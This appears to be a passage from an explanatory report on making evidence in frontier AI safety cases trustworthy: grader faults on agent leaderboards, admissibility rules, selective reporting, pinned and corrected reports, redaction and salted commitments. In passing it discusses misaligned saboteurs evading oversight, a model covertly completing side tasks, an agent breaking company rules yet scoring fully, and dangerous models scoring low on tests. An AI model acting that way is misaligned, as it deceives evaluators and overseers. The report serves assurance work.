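P(C | E₁ ∧ E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

A second piece of evidence is most useful when it would be surprising if the claim were false. If a rerun with the same grader and the same low-effort prompt has a 95% chance of another low score, that score can multiply the reviewer's confidence in C by at most 1/0.95, raising it from 61% to no more than 65%. If outside experts instead spend a month trying to get M over the threshold, and the reviewer gives them a 60% chance of failing overall and a 90% chance if C is true, their failure raises confidence to about 92%.

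Few people could defend probabilities like these to two decimal places. Barrett and colleagues tried the approach on Google DeepMind's safety case. The two reviewers valued having to look at the evidence from several angles but didn't find the resulting numbers directly useful. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also points out that Bloomfield and Rushby don't specify how high the value needs to be. The formula is still a good way to find the awkward question, which for M is how likely a dangerous model would have been to get the same score.

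### Sources that support a weaker claim

Barrett and colleagues found a gap of this kind in DeepMind's citations. The safety case states that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm without at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. It describes the support as expert consensus and cites two papers on whether such awareness is necessary. The reviewers concluded that the sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

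Another premise is that people working under Google's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The stated evidence is "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They offered two counterexamples from other companies: a faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012.

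The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike events were both accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice. But CrowdStrike alone shows that somebody with ordinary privileged access can do enormous damage without being stealthy. Pinning the cited papers would have made no difference, since nobody disputes what they contain.

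### Leaderboards with intact files and wrong scores

A test can also go wrong between the model's answer and the recorded score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two carefully maintained public leaderboards using only their published files. They were the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the leaderboard for τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Unlike the people who repaired Terminal-Bench, Liu accepted the benchmarks' grading rules and checked whether the software had applied them.

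HAL tested nine models on airline bookings with two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its instructions and tools. The Tool-Calling scaffold was written for this benchmark, and the Generalist was written for tasks of any kind. On the 41 tasks that involved the airline's database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower. This seemed to show that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialised work.

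The real cause was how conversations ended. The grader ran only if the agent used a tool that closed the conversation or the simulated customer replied with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit, so the grader never ran unless the agent had transferred the customer to a human. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL's software recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded those attempts by the same rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed.

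Some of that gain came from easy passes, because many of the tasks only require looking something up, and the benchmark passes these if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score rose by less, from 28% to 33%. But in all 23 of the newly passed attempts at those tasks, Liu found the required change among the agent's actions, so HAL had recorded real successes as failures.

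HAL's records of what the agents did were wrong too. To score an attempt, the grader replays the correct solution through the same software the agent used, and this software adds every step to one list. HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. The grader's steps appear in 68% of the 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contains a complete correct solution. A reviewer who reads transcripts like these to check a grader could be reading the grader's steps instead of the agent's.

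HAL's cost figures had a simpler fault. The software counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of the 134 runs with logs. The leaderboard lists one run of 50 airline tasks at $149.98, but it cost $74.99, and either price is believable for a run of that size.

On τ²-bench, Liu rescored old records with newer versions of the grading software.

| Part of τ²-bench | What had changed | Effect of rescoring |
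|---|---|---|
| Banking | Grading fixes, with a public warning that scores were not comparable | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | Criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, listed without such a warning | Models' scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
| Telecom | The program failed to recognise the type of agent in four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

In the telecom case, the program rebuilt the test without the tools that the simulated customer had used. It printed a warning for each failed call but still produced a score. One file's score fell from 99% to 17% with no error message.

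An assurance case could have pinned any of these scores along with the records behind them, and every digest would have matched. A provenance statement would have listed the correct model, harness and grader.

Liu's evidence comes from two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The audit also needed correcting, because an early version misclassified 73 attempts in which the grader's steps were in the middle of the record instead of at the end. But HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL errors on their own files. Each error came from individually sensible pieces of software that didn't fit together, and AI developers build their internal tests from the same kinds of pieces.

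### Model M with half its attempts graded

Suppose M's harness had the Generalist's problem, and the grader scored only 100 of the 200 attempts. It passed 18 of them, and the software recorded the other 182 as failures. If N is the number of tasks, g the number graded and k the number of passes, the true score s lies in this range:

k/N ≤ s ≤ (k + N − g)/N

18/200 ≤ s ≤ (18 + 200 − 100)/200

9% ≤ s ≤ 59%

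The published 9% is the lowest possible score, and is correct only if M failed all 100 ungraded attempts. If M did as well on the ungraded half as on the graded half, its score would be 18%. M would need 22 passes among the ungraded attempts to reach the threshold. Assuming that the two halves are alike is risky, because how an attempt ends may depend on how well it went. For example, an agent that hands the customer to a human has often given up.

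The developer can be sure that M is below 40 passes only if the grader has scored at least 179 attempts, because with 21 ungraded the highest possible total is 39. Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction beside every score, which takes a few lines of code. An attentive reader would have questioned "9%, with 50% graded". Liu also recommends labelling every recorded action with who produced it, and publishing a list of the changes whenever somebody rescores old results.

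### Limiting what each source can establish

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules that a program could apply before anyone acts on a piece of evidence. Koch writes about software, firmware and circuit boards, but the rules carry over to M. The evidence has to pass through six stages:

1. *Present.* The evaluation report is in the folder.
2. *Structurally complete.* All the required fields have entries.
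3. *Sufficient.* The evidence establishes every property that the claim requires.
4. *Admissible.* It concerns this exact version of M and the policy now in force.
5. *Eligible.* The other claims, approvals and exceptions needed for release are also in order.
6. *Authorized.* A last check, immediately before release, confirms that nothing has changed.

Reaching one stage never implies reaching the next. A digest helps mainly with the fourth stage, because it ties the evidence to one version of the system.

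The third stage has the most interesting rule. Every kind of source has a profile listing the properties it may establish, and somebody other than the source sets the profile. A claim c has enough support only if

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ [ properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e)) ]

Req(c) is the set of properties that the claim requires. The right-hand side contains every property that a passing item of evidence e declares and that the item's source is allowed to establish. For example, a unit test can't establish that a human approved something, and a list of software components can't establish that the software meets its requirements.

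Suppose the claim about M requires a measured score, a checked grader and adequate elicitation. The harness's profile allows only the measured score. If the harness's record also lists adequate elicitation, the strict version of Koch's system rejects the record. The developer then needs another source for adequate elicitation, such as an expert who studied the prompts.

Two more of Koch's rules would help here. The first blocks a claim when one item of evidence for it passes and another fails, so M's 44 on benchmark release 1.1 would block the claim despite its 18 on release 1.0. The second grades evidence by independence on five levels, from a model checking its own work to a check by a separate organisation. Asking a second AI model, or the same one with a new prompt, doesn't count as an outside review.

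*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded τ²-bench telecom runs. The benchmark's check, which looks mainly at the outcome, failed 231 of them. A program that checked the agents' actions against the company's rules flagged 160 of the 225 runs that had passed. In one of these, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended, restored the phone line anyway and received full marks. Two further methods raised the total number of runs failed or flagged to 407. Huang doesn't treat the remaining 49 as compliant, because nobody has shown that the four methods check everything that matters. One method had learned from the benchmark's pass and fail labels, so Huang doesn't count its agreement with the benchmark as independent evidence.

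Checks like these would catch a stale report, a test of the wrong model or a harness that supplies the evidence of its own quality. They wouldn't have caught HAL's ungraded attempts, because a harness is allowed to measure a score and HAL's produced one in the right format. A person also has to decide which properties a claim requires, and leaving one out has the same effect as an undeclared dependency in a reuse policy. Koch acknowledges that the system doesn't protect against incorrect requirements. So far, tests of the software show that it applies the rules as written, but Koch hasn't yet tried it on a real project.

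### How well do people and models judge support?

A person or program still has to read the evidence and decide whether it supports the claim. The largest body of data on how often authors get this wrong comes from medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had compared about 32,000 citations with their sources, and estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. One author, for example, wrote "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients". The rate hasn't improved since the 1980s. Individual studies vary a lot, but most found errors in more than a tenth of citations, even though the journals had editors and peer reviewers.

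Language models also cite real sources that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports an audit of 4,649 citations that AI agents gave in answers to biomedical questions, all of which led to real papers. One AI judge found that 15.9% of the papers didn't support the statement, and another found 10.6%. The first judge also found that nearly half gave only partial support. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support deeper in the papers. An older model, GPT-4o, did worse. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that about 30% of GPT-4o's statements weren't supported by the web pages it cited.

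Models do better when asked to check one source at a time. In an experiment reported in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), models overstated how closely published papers matched a new research question. When later asked to check each paper separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%).

A checker with those rates would be useful in a large assurance case, but not good enough to rely on alone. An air traffic control safety case can refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. If it cited each once and 17% of the citations were wrong, as in medicine, 68 would be wrong. The checker would catch 59 of them, miss 9 and wrongly reject about 20 correct citations. A person would then examine about 79 citations instead of 400, but the 9 missed errors would not be among them.

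In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run a paper's code as well as read its sources. A run counts as evidence for a claim only if its dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. They tested the system on 300 papers whose claims human annotators had judged. The system wrongly labelled 6.8% of the claims that annotators had found flawed or questionable as "supported". The rate was 15.3% for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with the same instructions, and 29.6% for a single request to a model. The system's caution also meant that it failed to confirm about 22% of the claims that annotators had accepted.

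Their smaller study with human reviewers suggests that unaided people miss many problems. Reviewers working alone found an average of 5.6 per paper. With the system's report, they found 9.4 in about a quarter of the time.

Rerunning released code is also an incomplete check because, as Liu observes, it reproduces any errors in the code. An agent that reran HAL's software would have obtained the published score and might well have marked it "supported".

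There is less evidence about assurance cases themselves. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) had four models review cases drawn in GSN. The reviews were often useful, but some were too generic or contained invented details, and the paper concluded that people were still needed. The models are now well out of date. The reviews were also scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, which does not measure how often a model accepts bad evidence.

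In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) trained programs to predict which elements of a case link to each other. Given one linked pair of elements and one unlinked pair, the programs ranked the linked pair higher about 76% of the time. This could help an author find a missing link, but it tests only whether a link is typical. A faulty test report attached to the usual kind of claim would still form a typical link, and Ikhwantri and Marijan don't present the method as a test of quality.

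### The runs nobody reports

Even a perfect judge of support can only judge the evidence in the folder. Suppose M has a 23% chance of solving each task, which puts it over the threshold. Chance alone would then take about 14% of runs below 40 passes. If the developer runs the test five times, the probability that at least one run comes in below the threshold is

1 − (1 − 0.14)⁵ ≈ 0.53

The developer can then pin that run, sign it and cite it, and every statement in the report will be true. (The calculation treats all the tasks as equally hard. If M always solves some and never solves others, its score will vary less.)

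Selective reporting doesn't require dishonesty. A developer might discard a run because the server crashed, but look for crashes more carefully after a high score than after a low one. Liu cites an audit by Charlie Masters and colleagues of 50 code repositories, none of which reported its failed or skipped runs. Masters and colleagues also showed that changing only the rule for reporting a fixed set of runs can reverse the ranking of the agents.

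A transparency log would help a great deal here if developers had to register each test in advance and log every run. If a developer has registered a plan to run the test once, or to report the average of five runs, it can't rerun the test and cite only a lucky result. Koch's system similarly forbids changing the acceptance criteria after a failure until the next cycle.

But the developer has both the weights and the tasks, so it could run the test privately and register it only once it knew what to expect. The log would contain every registered run, but readers couldn't tell that there had been others. An outside laboratory could prevent this by writing the tasks and keeping them secret from the developer. The laboratory would also know about every attempt.

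A complete log doesn't improve the runs in it, either. If all five used the same carelessly written prompt, their average would be precise but too low. The developer could also register only the benchmarks on which it expected M to do badly. Somebody also has to read the log, because openness, as Liu comments, "does not perform the audit". HAL has published 380 archives of detailed run records, but an outsider had to decrypt the files and replay the grader to discover that half of one agent's attempts had no grade.

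Registration is still worthwhile because the developer makes a specific promise, and reviewers can check whether the developer kept it. Without registration, they might have a suspicion but no way to test it.

### What Liu could do with fixed files

Liu's audit is also the best argument for pinning. The old records and the old versions of the grading software were still available, so Liu could install four versions side by side and change the software and the task data separately. Liu first checked this set-up by recomputing one official score, 24.74%, and got exactly the same figure. All the changes in the banking scores came from the software.

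HAL had installed its agents from a modified copy of the benchmark, in which the reference solutions to three of the 50 airline tasks were different. This could have undermined the whole comparison, but each record contained the reference solution HAL had used. Liu regraded everything with those solutions, and the overall figures stayed the same. If HAL had been overwriting its records, its maintainers could not have reproduced the errors, and the two sides might have spent the five weeks arguing about whose copy was right.

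Suppose a reviewer objects that the grader marked a correct answer as wrong in Model M's transcript 137. Because the manifest fixes both the transcript and the grader, the developer can't reply that the reviewer must have an old copy. They have to argue about whether the answer is correct.

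## How should pinned evidence be corrected, withdrawn or kept confidential?

Suppose the reviewer is right that the grader rejected a correct answer in transcript 137, which makes the report's score of 18 wrong. Leaving the file unchanged would mislead anyone thinking of relying on the report today. But editing it would hide the report as it stood on the day the developer decided to release Model M, and anyone who later asks why the developer did so needs that version.

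### Four ways to correct a report

| Policy | Can a later reader recover the original? | Can they see what changed? | Does the old link lead to the correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the file | Only from someone else's copy | No | Yes, but nothing marks the text as new |
| Overwrite it and add a changelog | Only from someone else's copy | Yes, if the changelog is complete | Yes |
| Publish a new version that supersedes the old one | Yes | Yes, by comparing the two | Only if the old version has a link to the new one |
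| Post a withdrawal notice | Yes, if the file stays available | They see that the author no longer stands by it | Yes, if the notice is at the old address |

Anthropic's corrected system cards come with changelogs. OpenAI used a simpler method for its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card is still dated 7 August 2025, but it has a new section 5, about monitoring the model's written reasoning, with a note that OpenAI added it on 24 April 2026. This increased the number of each later section by one, which the note does not explain. Sato, of METR, had referred readers to section 5.1.3.7 for details of METR's evaluation, and that section number no longer exists. Putting the new section at the end would have kept old citations working.

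METR avoids this problem by keeping both versions of a review. METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and again recommends the earlier review because it covers the report as METR first received it. Readers therefore sometimes need an older version, and a supersession notice should explain why the new one exists.

METR expected the public report to resemble the March draft, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised another review if any change affected its opinions. A digest of each draft would let readers check whether the public text matches the draft METR read.

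Most corrections are best handled by superseding the old evidence. Report 1.2 is still a true account of how the old grader scored M, so the developer should keep it and publish report 2.0 beside it. Withdrawal is better for evidence that nobody should use, such as invented transcripts, though the author can still keep it on file. For example, Wang and colleagues excluded the 34 skills with conflicting labels from their main evaluation but kept them for later checks.

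### A citation in two parts

An assurance case can serve both readers if each citation has a pinned reference for the record and a *status reference* for later corrections. The status reference is an address where the publisher posts notices about the pinned item. For Model M, the citation could look like this:

```
record:   report-1.2.pdf, sha256 9c41e07b
status:   developer's notices for the M evaluation report
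          maintainers' notices for benchmark release 1.0
checked:  3 June 2026, no notices
```

The first line never changes. After the correction, a reader who follows the developer's status address would find a new entry:

```
14 September 2026
report-1.2.pdf (9c41e07b) superseded by report-2.0.pdf (b70e52c4)
reason:  release 1.0 had a faulty grader and a missing file
effect:  18 tasks solved on release 1.0, 44 on release 1.1
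```

M needs two status addresses because the fault was in the benchmark, and the developer's page would not have shown it until the developer noticed.

If the publisher of a status page can edit old notices, readers can't tell what the page showed on the day of a decision, so each notice should be a signed entry in a log. A page with no notices shows only that nobody has posted one. If the page is offline, software about to approve a release should stop and ask a person, but a casual reader needs only a warning.

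Anthropic later revised its February verdict on bioweapon risk. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade" in a document of 186 pages. A case that pins the February report accurately records what Anthropic believed at the time, but a reader who has only the pinned file would not know the verdict had changed.

### Who must decide again?

Suppose M is already on sale when the maintainers publish release 1.1. If the developer recorded dependencies, a program can find everything that relied on grader d41b9e50 and mark it for review. People then have to review those items, starting with the test run and working up to the release decision.

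| Item | Who reviews it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test run of 18 May | Test team | The rerun gives 44 |
| Report 1.2 | Report's author | Report 2.0 supersedes it |
| "M solved 18 tasks on release 1.0, according to its grader" | Report's author | Still true |
| "M is below the 20% threshold" | The person responsible for the claim | False on the repaired test |
| "M needs no extra safeguards" | Whoever approved the release | Needs a new decision |
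| "Model N is no more dangerous than M", in another case | Model N's team | May be true, but no longer shows that N is below the threshold |

The last row is the easiest to miss, because another team wrote that case and may never open M's report. If a reviewer finds that a claim still holds, they should record why. Claims that depend only on that claim then need no further review.

Someone also has to decide what to do with M in the meantime. The developer should add the safeguards immediately, since it can remove them later but can't undo any harm done without them. The person who approved the release has an obvious motive to judge the correction unimportant, so a second person should sign the new decision.

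Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Each report must also discuss certain internal deployments since the previous report, and whether the decisions to deploy still look reasonable given what the company has learned since. The decision to release M needs the same kind of review.

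Corrections are fairly easy to include in new documents but harder to convey to readers of older ones. Anthropic (2026) reports in its transparency hub summaries of both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 that it raised its estimate of alignment risk in August, after incidents during cybersecurity testing made it less certain. The July system card for Claude Opus 5 relies on an earlier "very low" rating, and its readers would need a notice on the card or a status page to learn of the change.

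### Redacted reports

A developer may have good reason to redact part of a report if the text could reveal a trade secret, make a test easier to cheat or help someone build a weapon. The case should then list the digests of both the original and the redacted report.

The two digests don't show that the public version is the original with a few passages removed. An auditor with both files can compare them. The developer can also let everyone check, by building a Merkle tree from the report's passages:

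1. The developer adds secret random data to each passage, hashes it, and puts the root of the tree in the assurance case.
2. In the public version, the developer replaces each hidden passage with its digest. The visible passages come with their random data.
3. A reader hashes the visible passages, adds the digests of the hidden ones, and checks that the root matches.

A match shows that the visible text is unaltered and where passages are hidden, but only someone who has read those passages can judge whether they matter.

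METR read the unredacted report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR assessed the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons, the balance with the public interest, and whether the redacted text affected any of its disagreements. It thought the redactions were broadly justified, but that Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside.

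METR also learned things that even the full report left out. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions and disclosed that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. Without those problems, Opus 4.6 would probably have scored lower than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability, but made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A digest of the full report doesn't cover Anthropic's private answers, so an auditor who relies on such correspondence should record digests of it too.

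Outside reviewers sometimes withhold material themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that METR left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they can hold it to a specific statement.

Anthropic has committed to an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. People inside the company's governance structure decide whether a report meets that definition. As a partial check, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object.

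A test's scoring rules may need to stay secret too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a signed record for funding agencies that use AI to score applications. The record would let an auditor confirm that the agency used the approved model and scoring rubric without revealing either to applicants. It includes a digest of the original application, a digest of the cleaned-up text that the model received, and a list of suspicious content found during cleaning. A redacted safety report could usefully include a digest of the original report, a digest of the redacted version, and a list of what the developer removed and why.

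### Committing to a secret score

Suppose M's developer and an outside laboratory both run the 200-task test, and neither should see the other's score before finishing. Each could publish a digest of its score now and reveal the number later. But there are only 201 possible scores, from 0 to 200, so the laboratory can hash them all. These are the first eight characters of some of the SHA-256 digests:

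```
0     5feceb66
1     6b86b273
...
18    4ec9599f
```

If the developer published a digest starting with 4ec9599f, the laboratory would find the matching input after 19 tries. The worst case is 201 tries, which would take a fraction of a second.

The remedy is a *salt*, a long random number that the developer keeps secret and hashes together with the score:

c = H(r ‖ score)

Here r is the salt and c is the *commitment*, which the developer publishes. With a 256-bit salt, the laboratory would have to search 201 × 2²⁵⁶ combinations. When both sides have finished, the developer reveals r and the score, 18, and the laboratory recomputes c. To claim a different score, the developer would need another salt that gives the same c, which would be a collision in SHA-256.

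The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise a developer whose salt ended in 7 could claim that M had solved only 8 tasks rather than 18, because "…7" followed by "18" is the same text as "…71" followed by "8". Each item also needs its own salt. Otherwise anyone who saw one commitment opened could use its salt to guess the rest.

A commitment doesn't stop the developer from inventing a score or refusing to reveal the real one. The developer could also commit separately to scores of 18 and 44, then open whichever commitment was more convenient. To prevent this, each side should register exactly one commitment for each test, and readers should treat an unopened commitment as missing evidence.

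### When a file has to go

M's transcripts may describe steps in a dangerous project, so publishing them could be reckless. Deleting them would prevent anyone from rescoring the answers, so restricting access is usually better. Wang and colleagues record separately whether a malicious skill belongs in their benchmark and whether they may redistribute it. M's developer could likewise list all 200 transcripts in the manifest without publishing any.

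The law sometimes requires deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data that a company must keep under another law. Suppose a tester's home address appears in transcript 137, the tester asks the developer to erase it, and no exception applies. The developer must then remove the address, or delete the whole transcript if removing the address is not enough.

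Deletion is much easier if the developer salted each transcript's digest from the start. The developer can then destroy the transcript, its salt and any backups, and leave the digest in the manifest with the date and reason for the deletion. The other 199 transcripts still match their digests. Someone could guess a short item, such as a phone number, from an unsalted digest, so the digest itself might count as personal data. Destroying the salt prevents this, although a regulator might still ask what the remaining record reveals.

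If the developer kept the salt, anyone who has it can use the digest to check whether a copy of the transcript is genuine, which could be useful for hazardous files. Without the salt, even an exact copy can't be matched to the digest. A timestamp on the digest remains valid either way, but nobody can rescore the missing answer. Losing one transcript leaves M's total uncertain by at most one task.

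### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The state law *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

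| Text | What the company must update | What it must keep | Exact version or digest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | The article sets no period | Neither |
| EU code, transparency chapter | Model documentation | Earlier versions, until ten years after the model goes on the market | A version number for the document, and a hash of the model only as an example |
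| EU code, safety and security chapter | Safety report, usually at least every six months for the company's most capable models | Details of evaluations and safeguards, for ten years after the model goes on the market | A version number, date and changelog for each update |
| SB 53 | Safety framework, with material changes published within 30 days | Redacted information, for five years | Neither |

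The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) comes closest to the supersession policy, because companies agree to keep every earlier version of their documentation. They agree to protect it from "unintended alterations", though the chapter doesn't specify how. When the EU's AI Office asks for information, companies provide the most up-to-date version, so an official investigating an old decision may have to ask for the older one.

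The documentation form that accompanies the chapter asks for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. It suggests a secure hash if the company distributes the model's files, or a web address if the model is a hosted service. A web address would not identify the exact weights, as a hash would.

Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company must update its report if it has reason to think that its argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. The fault in M's grader would very likely be such a reason. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but five samples can easily miss a faulty grader. If M's grader had wrongly failed 22 of the 200 answers, five random samples would include at least one of those mistakes only about 45% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples later, which gives developers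 a reason to keep the full set.

SB 53 is weaker on old versions. A company that changes its safety framework must publish the new text and a justification, but the law doesn't require it to keep the old text online. If a company redacts a document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as confidentiality allows. A company must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified model, but the company's own framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial.

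None of these provisions requires a digest of a test report, but SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If M's benchmark concerned such a risk, the developer could probably defend having published the score of 18 in May. The same claim would be much harder to defend once the developer had seen the score of 44.
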